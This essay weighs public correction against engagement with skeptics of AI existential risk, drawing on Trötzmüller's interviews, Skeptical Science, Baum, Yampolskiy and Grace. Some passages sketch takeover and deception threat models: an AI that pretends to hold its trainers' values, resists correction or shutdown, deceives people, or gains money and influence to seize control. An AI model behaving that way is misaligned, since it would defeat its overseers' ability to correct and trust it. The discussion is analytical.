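# Public correction and engagement with skeptics in emerging scientific fields

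## The question and where it comes from

When researchers warn of a danger and other people doubt it, the researchers can respond in two ways. Public correction means telling a wide audience that a skeptical claim is false, and why. Engagement means discussing the disagreement with the skeptics, in an exchange that may change either side's view. A skeptic is anyone who doubts a field's main claim, whatever their motive, and the term is meant neutrally. Climate scientists and their allies have practised public correction for about two decades. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether to do the same.

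A short exchange in July 2022 on a web forum for effective altruists stated the choice plainly. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with money and careers. Some think that AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, deserves a large share of both, while others think it already gets too much.

### Twenty-two skeptics and a proposal

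For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 people. He asked them whether the development of general AI can plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside cases in which bad actors deliberately use AI as a tool, and whether effective altruists overrate AI safety as a cause. He interviewed only people who doubted the extinction risk or thought the cause overrated.

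His extinction question is close to the usual meaning of existential risk from AI, which is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Advanced AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most human intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans. The worry is that developers will build such systems, fail to give them the goals they intended, and then be unable to correct or switch off something more capable than themselves. Trötzmüller's wording covers that kind of accident but not deliberate misuse. It also leaves out harm from narrower systems, which some of his interviewees thought the movement neglected. The terms are imprecise. One reader of the post asked for a definition of general intelligence and called the concept ill posed, and two people can easily disagree about the risk because one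 is imagining better office software and the other a machine that outwits governments.

The interviewees' objections varied. Some thought current methods lack an ingredient that nobody has identified, so progress in machine learning is not evidence that AGI is near. Others accepted that AGI might be built but doubted its power, because it would need chips, electricity, money and human accomplices, and somebody would notice. Some thought alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) was easy, while others thought it was impossible because human goals conflict and keep changing. Much of the skepticism was about the movement more than the machines. Interviewees complained that the case relied on a few thinkers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, or that researchers had a personal stake in their own problem being important. One interviewee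 drew a contrast with climate science, arguing that the workings of the atmosphere are clear in detail, whereas everything they heard about AI was by analogy.

These interviews provide only a list of objections. Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up, and in the comments he warned that his sample was biased and that many of the people he spoke to did think extinction plausible. Sixty percent of the interviewees had spent 50 hours or less on the subject, and a little over half did no AI work in their jobs. Denise Melchin, another commenter, pointed out that anyone looking for the best skeptical arguments would do better to ask people with more exposure. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. One interviewee predicted that a computer asked when AGI would arrive might repeat some expert's answer but would never produce a reasonable forecast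 of its own, a claim few people would make so flatly today.

Trötzmüller concluded from the conversations that there was a communication problem. He thought some skeptics reasoned well, while others relied on arguments without having seen the convincing refutations that already existed, and had stopped thinking there. He therefore suggested that people working on AI safety use Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against human-caused climate change, as a model for explaining their subject to the public. He was looking for collaborators to build a similar site.

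The next day a commenter signing as Marshall praised the interviews and questioned the model. Skeptical Science exists largely to rebut misinformation, Marshall wrote, and that seems appropriate because climate scientists essentially agree that humans are causing climate change. Before anyone built the equivalent for AI, two questions needed an answer:

- Do experts agree to an equally high degree on the existential risks of AI?
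- Has anyone thoroughly refuted all of the skeptics' strongest arguments, with evidence and logic?

Marshall suggested that if the answer to either question was no, more groundwork like the interviews should perhaps come first. Prominent skeptics and proponents might also debate each other in plain language.

Eli Rose answered the question about experts with a flat no, adding that AI risk is not a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear whose agreement would count. Technical AI researchers may be the best candidates, but they work on particular problems, and forecasting where their progress leads is a different skill. Marshall agreed and drew the distinction that frames the question: a campaign to educate skeptics suits a mature field with high consensus, while constructive engagement with them helps a young field with low consensus to advance.

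This rule of thumb is sensible but less precise than it looks. A scientific consensus is broad agreement on a stated claim among the people competent to judge it, so whether one exists depends on the claim. Climate scientists agree that humans are causing the planet to warm, which is far from agreeing that warming could end civilization. Asking for equal agreement on existential risk from AI holds a forecast of catastrophe to a standard that climate science meets for a more modest claim. The demand about refutation is also severe. Taken literally, it would rule out correcting any weak objection while a single strong one remained unrefuted.

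### How Skeptical Science works

John Cook, an Australian web and database programmer with a physics degree, started Skeptical Science in 2007. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Skeptical Science Founder John Cook* (2010), he was prompted by an argument with his father-in-law and a speech by James Inhofe, the Oklahoma senator who called human-caused warming a hoax. Cook began to catalogue skeptics' claims and check each one against peer-reviewed research, which other experts vet before a journal publishes it. He complained that existing rebuttal sites often cited other blogs. *The story of Skeptical Science*, by Bärbel Winkler and Cook, describes the result as a private database for answering relatives, which Cook put online in July 2007. By the end of 2010, about 400,000 people a month were reading it.

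Skeptical Science centers on a numbered list, *Global Warming & Climate Change Myths*, which quotes each skeptical claim beside a one-line answer. The second claim is "It's the sun," and the answer is that the sun and the climate have moved in opposite directions over the last 35 years of warming. The fourth is "There is no consensus," and the answer is that 97% of climate experts agree that humans are causing global warming. Readers can sort the claims by popularity or type, or refer to them by permanent numbers. Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, put the total at 250 rebuttals.

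Behind each line is a longer article, and many of the articles come in more than one version. Cook (2010) announced the multiple versions, which Trötzmüller later admired, in *Plain English climate science*. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climatologist, had proposed answers at several depths. Cook labelled them Basic, Intermediate and Advanced, and marked them with the green circle, blue square and black diamond used for ski runs. The 119 existing rebuttals became the Intermediate tier, and volunteers began writing Basic ones, which Cook made the priority because he meant the site for the general public. Each page opens at the easiest level available. One reader objected that even the Basic text required an advanced undergraduate's English. About a dozen people were writing rebuttals at the time, and some 60 others criticized the drafts. Cook also went back over his own early answers because he had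 decided that a number of them were simplistic.

Cook told Yale Climate Connections that he aimed at the large undecided majority because diehard skeptics seldom change their positions. The Skeptical Science mission statement gives the goal as debunking misinformation that harms humanity's ability to deal with climate change. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. Winkler and Cook (2026), in *Results of the Skeptical Science experiment and impacts on relaunched website*, say that after a planned relaunch, rebuttals will also name the logical fallacy behind the myth, where one applies.

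The first entry on the list, "Climate's changed before", shows how much judgment public correction takes even in a settled field. Skeptical Science's *What does past climate change tell us about global warming?* opens with a passage from the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen about ice ages and earlier warm periods. It then gives a short answer, that greenhouse gases drove most ancient climate changes and human emissions are driving this one, followed by a few plain paragraphs and a long account of the geology. In the comments, one reader asked what was actually wrong in Lindzen's words. Another replied that nothing was directly wrong, but that the passage implied humans cannot be responsible now. So the rebuttal corrects an inference that its writer attributes to Lindzen. The page also describes anyone who offers the line dismissively as either ignorant or trying to mislead readers. That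 may help an undecided reader, but it is a poor way to begin a conversation with Lindzen.

### The format without the purpose

Trötzmüller said he chose Skeptical Science for its accessibility. He wanted AI safety material that the general public could use, and he singled out the site's levels of difficulty. The same list of ideas included a hotline for curious effective altruists and a new round of interviews using Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree search for cruxes, the beliefs that would change their views if they learned those beliefs were wrong. His proposals thus ranged from public correction to engagement with skeptics, and he did not treat the two as competing.

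The format does not depend on the purpose. A numbered list of objections, answered at several depths and with sources, could give the best reply from each side and mark which disputes are open, without a verdict on every objection. One commenter, Raphaël S, made a similar suggestion when he proposed mapping the arguments and counterarguments on Kialo, a web application for that job, and Trötzmüller later helped to build *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide. A commenter called niplav observed that the most rigorous treatments, such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, were not the ones people mostly shared and read, and one of the interviewees was tired of being sent Yudkowsky's short stories instead. Better-organized explanations would help with this problem whoever turned out to be right about the risk.

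The column headed "What the Science Says" does not carry over to AI so easily. Cook could fill it from the journals. Someone writing the AI version in 2022 would have had to fill many of the rows with arguments, and would have had no counterpart to the 97% in the fourth row.

### Who is listening

Correction and engagement address different people and have different goals. A corrector speaks to onlookers, and the skeptic supplies the claim but need not take part. The corrector regards the answer as known and wants to pass it on, so the effort succeeds if fewer onlookers believe the false claim afterwards. Someone who engages speaks to the skeptic and wants to find out why the two of them disagree. That can go well without anyone changing sides, for instance if both can identify the crux of their disagreement, or if the field drops a bad argument because an outsider exposed it. Trötzmüller's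 interviews were a mild form of engagement. He raised counterarguments mainly to understand his interviewees better, and he reported that he had not meaningfully changed his own position but had a much deeper appreciation of the variety of theirs. His 22 conversations produced no reported converts, so they would have failed as correction, but they were worth having as research into the disagreement.

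The "public" also includes groups whose differences matter for the choice. Most people cannot check an argument about superintelligence and have to judge whom to trust. Policymakers are in much the same position, but they must decide whether to act while the experts are still arguing, so the degree of confidence and the consequences of error matter as much to them as the conclusion. Researchers in nearby fields, especially machine learning, can check parts of the argument and may find mistakes in it. Their opinions also make up much of whatever consensus the public later hears about. Correcting these researchers as if they were laypeople would presuppose the agreement that Marshall asked for evidence of.

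Trötzmüller's interviewees do not fit neatly into any of these audiences. A quarter of them worked with AI professionally, and all were found through a movement that already seriously considered funding work on the risk. Their answers about what would have persuaded them are therefore only weak evidence of what would persuade a legislator.

### Three positions

People who think the warning about AI is sound can take one of three positions on how to answer those who doubt it.

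Experts can correct bad arguments in public now. The case for doing so is that the stakes are high, bad arguments spread while experts deliberate, and many skeptics hold their opinion only because they have never heard a good answer. Trötzmüller's experience lends some support to the last point. This case holds only if corrections change minds and the corrected claims are false.

They can engage first, as Marshall advised, and leave campaigns of correction until experts agree and the strongest objections have been answered. This assumes that exchanges with skeptics will improve the theory or narrow the dispute, and that there is time to wait. It also requires a way to tell when the field has matured, which is hard to find given Rose's doubt about who the experts are.

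Or they can decide claim by claim whether public correction is appropriate, rather than for a whole field at once. Trötzmüller's interviewees made different kinds of claims. One said that an AI could not learn to deceive people, because nobody could build a training ground full of simulated humans. Experiments can provide evidence on that, and if they show deception, a corrector can say so without waiting for agreement about extinction. Another said that a single superintelligence could never defeat a humanity organized in large groups, which no experiment has tested and which reasonable people may go on disputing. Advocates of this approach would correct the first claim once there was evidence against it and debate the second with the skeptics. Somebody would still have to sort the claims, and the people most willing to do that tend to have taken a side already.

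## The case for correcting skeptics in public

Seth Baum made the fullest argument for correcting AI skeptics in public in two 2018 papers, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* and *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, four years before Trötzmüller's interviews. Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization as a whole. Logan and Braga (2020) reprinted both papers in *AI and the Singularity* alongside several essays by skeptics, including one of their own that rejects the idea of computers becoming smarter than their makers. Baum asked how to respond to false claims about superintelligence, whoever makes them, and took no side on whether it is likely or dangerous. Hardly anyone had studied that question, so he took most of his answers from research on climate change, health and tobacco.

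### Reasons not to wait

One reason to correct false claims early is that they stay in memory even after people accept that they are false. Baum describes early experiments in which people heard a story, for example about a fire caused by volatile chemicals, and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They acknowledged this when asked directly, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Psychologists call this continued influence, and explain that a new version of a memory does not overwrite the old one, which fades only gradually. So a person who has heard that nobody is trying to build AGI may accept the correction and still think of AGI as science fiction.

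That finding is a problem for a site like Skeptical Science, which mostly answers claims its readers have already heard. It better supports reaching people before they hear the false claim. Baum therefore put prevention ahead of correction, though he admitted that researchers had studied prevention much less.

A second reason is that some doubt is manufactured. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, tells the best-known story of this kind, and Baum relies on it. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by C. C. Little, a decorated geneticist who believed that genetic weakness, not smoking, caused cancer. The committee promoted scientists whose views helped the industry. It only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was too unsettled to justify regulation, not that cigarettes were safe.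 This approach, which became known as the tobacco strategy, worked partly because some of the uncertainty was real. The evidence linking smoking to cancer was already substantial in the 1950s, but less conclusive than it is now.

Other industries copied the method for acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. Philippe Grandjean, who studies the health effects of mercury, reported that the tuna industry once spent $25 million on advertisements attacking research by him and others, more than all the grant money he had received for mercury research in his career. Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes found in 2017 that ExxonMobil expressed far more doubt about climate change in its newspaper advertisements than in its internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. Scientists are badly placed to resist such campaigns because they avoid claiming more than they can establish and end their papers with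 calls for more research that opponents can quote.

News coverage then spreads the doubt further. Reporters who want to be fair look for two sides, and they create false balance when they give both equal weight even though the evidence heavily favors one. In *Balance as Bias*, Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004) measured this in coverage of global warming. They took a random sample of 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and sorted the relevant ones by how they treated the human contribution to warming. Although climate scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing, about 53% of these articles gave roughly equal attention to that view and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution,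 6% stressed the doubts about it, and 6% presented only the human contribution.

The study examined what newspapers printed and didn't measure its effect on readers' beliefs. Its method also required a consensus to compare the coverage against. An article that quotes one researcher who fears superintelligence and one who doesn't may accurately report how researchers disagree, and nobody can call it falsely balanced without knowing what an accurate balance would be.

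The last reason is that delay could be dangerous. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, writes that denial of climate change delayed government action for years and that denial of AI risk could do more harm. The climate warms by a few degrees over a century. If an AI improved itself very quickly, he argues, the equivalent would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week, and nobody would have time to win the argument afterwards. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, also makes the comparison with climate skepticism and warns that skepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) Baum, who is more restrained, says that the world should not wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic, since by then it might be too late to act.

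High stakes do not always favor the person giving the warning. In the summary of his first paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum points out that false information could lead people to build a dangerous superintelligence, or stop them from building a good one that would have prevented some other catastrophe. Yampolskiy comes close to making the evidence irrelevant when he writes that even a tiny probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, seems to count against the skeptics. The same reasoning would support any prediction of a large enough disaster. High stakes are a good reason to look into a warning sooner and to take precautions while the claim is still in doubt, but not to call it settled.

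### Stopping a false claim before it spreads

Baum proposes five ways to prevent misinformation about superintelligence. He would begin by educating influential people, such as scholars, celebrities and journalists. These people are busy, and some have already taken a position in print, so he suspects it is better to focus on those who have not made up their minds.

Baum's model is the outreach to television weather presenters, who are the main source of news about environmental science for many Americans. Meteorologists as a group have been more skeptical of global warming than most other earth scientists, and forecasting the next few days is a different skill from projecting the climate over decades. Climate experts therefore began to brief the presenters. In 2009, for instance, 15 presenters from the Midwest attended a session at the Field Museum in Chicago. Baum saw the same mismatch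 between expertise and reporters' questions in AI. Most AI researchers work on narrow systems, which do a limited range of tasks, yet reporters ask them about AGI as if it were their subject.

He is right about the mismatch, but the two briefings would contain very different evidence. A climatologist can show a weather presenter decades of measurements and a physical theory that explains them. In 2018 a specialist in AGI could offer mostly arguments, many of which other specialists disputed. The AI researcher is also closer to the disputed subject than the weather presenter, because AGI, if it comes, will probably come out of ordinary AI research. Someone who builds these systems may have noticed something the AGI specialist has missed.

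Where education fails, Baum would impose consequences on people who make false claims. He takes the idea from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who studied two American arguments over health care. In the 1990s Betsy McCaughey, a scholar and politician, spread the false claim that President Clinton's plan would prevent people from keeping their doctors, and her work won a National Magazine Award. In the 2000s she spread the false claim that President Obama's plan would set up "death panels" to deny care to the elderly, and this time critics damaged her reputation. Nyhan concluded that because false beliefs are so hard to correct, shaming their sources may work better. To test a similar idea, he and Jason Reifler later sent letters to a random selection of state legislators, warning of the harm to their reputations and election prospects if the fact-checking organization PolitiFact caught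 them making a false statement. Legislators who received the letters were significantly less likely to make false statements.

Baum suggested applying the method to Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, with a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". Pinker had written that he knew of no projects to build AGI, but Baum had counted 45, including one at Harvard.

Baum also conceded several drawbacks. Public criticism spoils relationships, and a developer who has been criticised may stop listening to advice about safety. The critic may become known for negativity or for wanting to restrict speech. A professional contrarian may enjoy the attention and gain from it, especially in a televised debate, where practised performers can beat better-informed scientists. He therefore recommended the tactic only for selected cases. The experiment with legislators also supports a narrow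 use. Politicians make many checkable statements and face voters, whereas much of the argument about superintelligence is about forecasts that fact-checkers cannot rate. Pinker's remark about AGI projects was checkable, unlike his opinion that AI is unlikely to turn on people. A campaign to embarrass him over the remark would very likely discourage others from voicing that opinion.

Baum's third proposal deals with companies, which have an interest in making their products sound safe. He thought customers, investors and staff could push them toward accuracy, and he cited the Google employees who in 2018 turned their company away from Project Maven, a military AI contract. He would even tolerate some self-congratulation, because it can still inform people. For example, an oil company that boasts of its solar panels is greenwashing, or claiming environmental credit it has not earned, but its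 advertisement may still tell people that warming is real.

Baum would also steer journalists toward open questions, so that they can present two sides without reopening a settled question. For climate change, that might mean a debate about carbon taxes or nuclear power. For superintelligence, he suggested government regulation or the values that a superintelligent system should have. But elsewhere in the same paper, he says that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. A newspaper that went straight to regulation would hide that disagreement from its readers, which is no better than presenting a settled question as open.

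The fifth way is the law. In 1999 the US Justice Department sued nine tobacco companies and two trade organizations, and in 2006 a federal court found that they had conspired to deceive the public. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009, about half a century after the deception began. Baum expected the law to play little part in AI, because courts are slow and because many claims about superintelligence cannot be proved rigorously enough for a court.

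### Correcting one that has spread

Baum made four proposals for responding to claims already in circulation. One is to build agreement among experts and then publicize it. Studies of climate opinion had found that people who reject the science tend to believe that scientists are divided, and that telling them about the consensus increases acceptance. This is why Skeptical Science's list includes the 97% figure. But Baum acknowledged that on superintelligence there was "rather little consensus" to publicize. Experts disagreed on whether it was possible, when it might arrive, and whether its makers could detect a dangerous system before it learned to deceive them. They would first have to reach agreement based on the best available analysis, not for the sake of agreeing. He suggested starting with easy points, such as the fact that several groups were trying to build AGI.

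This admission changes what Baum's paper recommends. He proposes building consensus through research articles, conferences and private correspondence, which is how researchers ordinarily argue with one another. So on questions that experts have yet to resolve, the most careful advocate of public correction asks for roughly what Marshall asked for on the forum four years later. Baum reserves immediate correction for a smaller set of claims that are already clearly false.

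Another proposal is to address people's reasons for preferring a false belief. People accept information more readily when it does not threaten their view of the world or of themselves, and a machine that surpasses humans threatens both. An AI researcher may also resent predictions of superintelligence because earlier hype ended in "AI winters", when funders lost patience and withdrew. Baum advises first affirming what the listener values. With the AI researcher, this means acknowledging the field's impressive work before explaining why superintelligence may still deserve attention. He applies the same approach to people who want superintelligence to be possible, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose stated goal since his teens has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire, and to people who have built careers on catastrophic risk and would be disappointed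 to find that the risk was lower.

So far this is ordinary tact, which would help in a private conversation as much as in a public campaign. Baum goes further by suggesting rewards for accurate beliefs. If AI researchers keep quiet about superintelligence because they fear for their funding and reputation, he says, conference slots and grants could go to those who take the possibility seriously. He notes that this assumes those researchers are right. Such rewards would also damage the consensus he wants to build. Outsiders give weight to expert agreement because they assume it is based on evidence. If grants depended on experts' views, a survey of those views would partly reflect who got the grants, and skeptics would be right to say so. Funding research on the question would avoid this problem, as long as the funding did not depend on the result.

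The remaining two proposals concern the message. Inoculation warns people about a false claim before they hear it, and can explain why someone might spread it. Detailed refutation explains what is wrong, what is right, and how we know. Teachers have used it successfully to clear up students' misconceptions, but it needs a reader's full attention. Baum thought it suited experts and seminars better than television or social media, and he warned against simply announcing that a claim is false, which may only reinforce it. His advice suggests that the long articles behind Skeptical Science's list are more likely to convince committed readers than the one-line answers are to convince casual ones.

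### Skeptics as deniers

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Baum's countermeasures three years later with much less hesitation. He compares AI risk skepticism to denial of climate change and evolution, and says it is important to call it out in the same way. He defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", adapting the definition from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He then sorts several dozen objections under headings such as priorities, technical matters and ethics, and answers most of them in a few sentences.

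Some of his answers are good. When skeptics object that an AI without a body cannot hurt anyone, he replies that a system with internet access could hire people and move money. When they object that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, he replies that the danger depends on what a system does, not on what it feels. A public list of corrections could use both answers, and neither depends on a consensus about extinction.

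The problem with Yampolskiy's definition is its reference to a consensus. He says that a broad one exists "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. But the agreement he describes is about the importance of making AI safe and beneficial, which many skeptics about superintelligence would also support. Later he considers the objection that most AI researchers are not worried. He disputes that this is their view, and adds that it would not matter anyway because reality is not decided by vote. In his conclusion he writes that AI safety developed outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical.

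A minority can be right, as Yampolskiy says, citing continental drift. But someone who relies on that argument cannot also accuse the majority of denying a consensus. He avoids this contradiction by arguing that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, just as an authority on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. The argument has some force, since safety is a specialty of its own. But it also means that the people who count as experts are largely those who found the warning persuasive enough to make a career of safety.

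His paper is milder than its vocabulary suggests. He calls the skeptics smart and ethical, and credits early skeptics with curbing wild predictions about AI. He reserves "pure denialism" for those who deny the risks of existing systems. He accepts that doubt about superintelligence is properly called skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a machine. He also discloses that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if his field flourished.

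In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) similarly distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who accept that there is some danger but question its extent. They then classify both by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings that include "Crux of Time Illusion" and "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion". This labels objections as mistakes before arguing against them, and sometimes the argument does not support the label. For example, they list as an error the common objection that no clear path leads from current methods to AGI, then grant that it may be true and reply that safety research needs all the time it can get. That is a fair reason to start work early, but it does not show that the skeptic made a mistake.

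They also cite Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety himself, for the opinion that things have a 90% chance of going well by default. Someone who sees a 10% chance of things going badly is not denying the risk, and classing Shah among the mistaken confuses doubt about the warning with disagreement about the size of the risk.

The survey does better where it answers an argument on its merits. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. According to the reply, a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe. This shows what is wrong with Ng's analogy, though it doesn't settle how soon the danger might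 come.

Both surveys rely on education as the remedy. Yampolskiy finds it hard to see how an intelligent person could study the best literature and remain unconvinced. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers some support, since the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. That finding is equally consistent with ignorance causing skepticism and with people reading further only if the first arguments appeal to them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy themselves report a version of the second explanation, in which only the half-persuaded reach the deeper arguments. Believers would then notice that nearly everyone who knows those arguments agrees with them, and would become more confident than they should be. Only a study that gave the literature to people who had not chosen to read it could distinguish between these explanations.

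### Who gains from doubt, and who from alarm

The comparison with tobacco depends on motives. If AI skeptics resemble the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, then engaging with them is naive, because no argument will persuade someone whose purpose is to keep the question open. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Baum calls skepticism politicized when the skeptic voices it to gain something other than a better understanding. Such skepticism is hard to identify, as he says, because one remark can serve both purposes and people can sincerely believe claims they profit from.

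In 2018 Baum found only hints that skeptics of AI risk were arguing in bad faith. They were not running advertising campaigns, and most of them argued politely, often in peer-reviewed journals. Oren Etzioni, who led an AI research institute, added an apology to an article that included a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Of the 45 AGI projects Baum had surveyed, two dismissed the risks. The hints concerned skeptics' possible motives. Some academics seemed anxious to protect their field from another AI winter, Pinker's doubts suited his wider story of human progress, and a few executives, such as Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, had commercial reasons to play down the danger. Baum neither offered nor claimed to have proof of bad faith in any of these cases.

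He thought a campaign of doubt about superintelligence could be unusually effective if one began. The people who know the technology best are the ones building it, as if tobacco agronomists had been the ones to study whether tobacco causes cancer. Many computer scientists were already sincerely skeptical, so a company would not have to recruit any. Some of the companies involved also control the search engines and social networks where people would hear about the dispute.

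The companies and their investors have since begun to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that started with more than $100 million. Its stated aim was a single national AI policy instead of differing state laws, which it said would slow innovation and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. It also reported about $26 million in federal lobbying for 2025, which includes lobbying on issues other than AI. On the other side, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that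 supports AI safeguards and candidates who favor them.

These sums make Baum's observation that nobody was running a major operation out of date, but they are stronger evidence of opposition to regulation than of an effort to spread doubt. A company that believes AI is dangerous can still oppose a state law because complying with fifty different laws would be expensive. To show that the industry was following the tobacco strategy, a critic would need evidence like that found against ExxonMobil, whose private assessment of the risk differed from its public one.

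Industry leaders also disagree about the risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was skeptical of speculative and futuristic predictions about AI and wanted full attention on its current problems. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI unit, called in 2023 for an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The tobacco story includes no industry leader who made a similar call.

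Critics also say that AI companies' warnings are good for business. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power and makes the company look responsible, and it may help the company shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Baum foresaw part of this when he wrote that AI companies might express concern about superintelligence to avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their good deeds. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss critics who say that Elon Musk warns about AI to sell products or win a technical race, and others who accuse nonprofit safety groups of inventing a threat to raise money. They reply that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the first of these charges appeared, and that people seeking wealth would be unlikely to choose an obscure and difficult research topic. The reply about Musk is weak, because people can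 give money to a cause that also serves their interests. The reply about nonprofits answers the charge of fraud better than it answers the milder suspicion that people paid to study a danger will tend to find one.

Each side can keep attributing the other's views to psychology or self-interest. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in the AI risk debate, records six who blamed delays in safety work on complacency or denial, arguing that researchers and institutions find the risks too unsettling to face. It also records one who attributed talk of extinction to the status anxiety of prominent men in science, who are used to being the cleverest people around and now face a machine that might replace them. Either account might be true of particular people, but neither bears on whether a superintelligent system would be controllable. Baum and Yampolskiy both quote Upton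 Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, but the remark applies equally to someone whose salary depends on the danger being real.

A motive does not show that an argument is false, but it can be a reason to give someone's word less weight. People who have to rely on testimony benefit from knowing who paid for a study, or that a proposed law would lower the value of an executive's shares, as long as people who warn of risks make the same disclosures. Readers who can follow a skeptic's reasoning need an answer to it. Yampolskiy, who admits that researchers on his own side have biases too, suggests that juries of scientists from other fields settle disputed claims, with each jury responsible only for weighing the evidence for a particular claim. The juries would have to hear the skeptics' case from the skeptics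 themselves.

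## The case for engaging skeptics while a field is young

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can judge a dispute by learning the opposing arguments only from their own teachers, because only people who believe those arguments will defend them in earnest. Trötzmüller took roughly this approach in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, letting skeptics speak for themselves. Most of the statements he published are direct quotations, and he asked interviewees to approve his summaries of long answers.

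Mill wanted unpopular opinions kept in circulation because they may be true, or may be mostly false but still contain something that the accepted opinion leaves out. Even if an opinion is entirely false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget why they believe what they do. Mill was writing against censorship and against the social pressure that keeps dissenters quiet. Public correction is not censorship, and he would probably have counted Skeptical Science's rebuttals, which silence nobody, as part of the discussion. Baum's idea of damaging the reputations of people who make false claims comes closer to what worried him.

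Mill's account of when to trust a belief matters more for a young field. He argued that people may rely on a belief when they have invited everyone to refute it and nobody has managed to. He thought that even Newton's physics owed some of its authority to this test, which a new theory has not yet been through. Mill also expected, and welcomed, a fall in the number of disputed questions as knowledge advanced, so his argument applies with more force to a new claim than to an old, well-tested one.

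Critics are useful at this stage because they often know things that believers do not. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees, a translator, had heard for decades that machines were about to take over the job. The translator agreed that the software had become quite good, but still had to fix its errors at work. Someone who knows the software only from its test scores would miss those errors.

### What three skeptics argue

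In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI. She thought somebody could probably fill some of them. The argument is that if people build AI systems more capable than humans, the systems will probably pursue goals. Those goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future about as worthless to humans as an empty universe. The systems will also be able to take control, either suddenly or by accumulating money and influence.

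Grace objected to the first step by arguing that a system can pursue a goal in a weak sense or a strong one. A utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on a single measure of success, has a reason to seize any resource that might help. She imagined one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if energy is scarce they will fight over it. A useful system need not be a maximizer. For example, a house-tidying robot could run on a huge number of fixed responses to situations and never look for new ways to tidy. If maximizers are as dangerous as the argument claims, buyers have a reason to prefer the robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means.

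On the second step, Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If an AI's values left out one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, the result might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that people make this kind of omission when they write down human values from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and image generators rarely forget the nose. An AI trained on human values might therefore end up with values as close to ours as one person's are to another's. She allowed for a serious exception, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to hold the values its trainers want.

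Grace disputed the third step, arguing that human power comes less from individual intelligence than from shared and accumulated knowledge. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person is therefore unlikely to invent more than a whole society. But Grace also guessed that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which would restore much of their advantage.

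She described how the world might look if each objection turned out to matter, so that readers could check later. One of these sketches no longer matches the market well. In it, most demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, and few systems acted on their own. Companies have since worked hard to build and sell agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. She was still right to distinguish such agents from ones that want to control everything, because an agent can finish a programming job without that goal.

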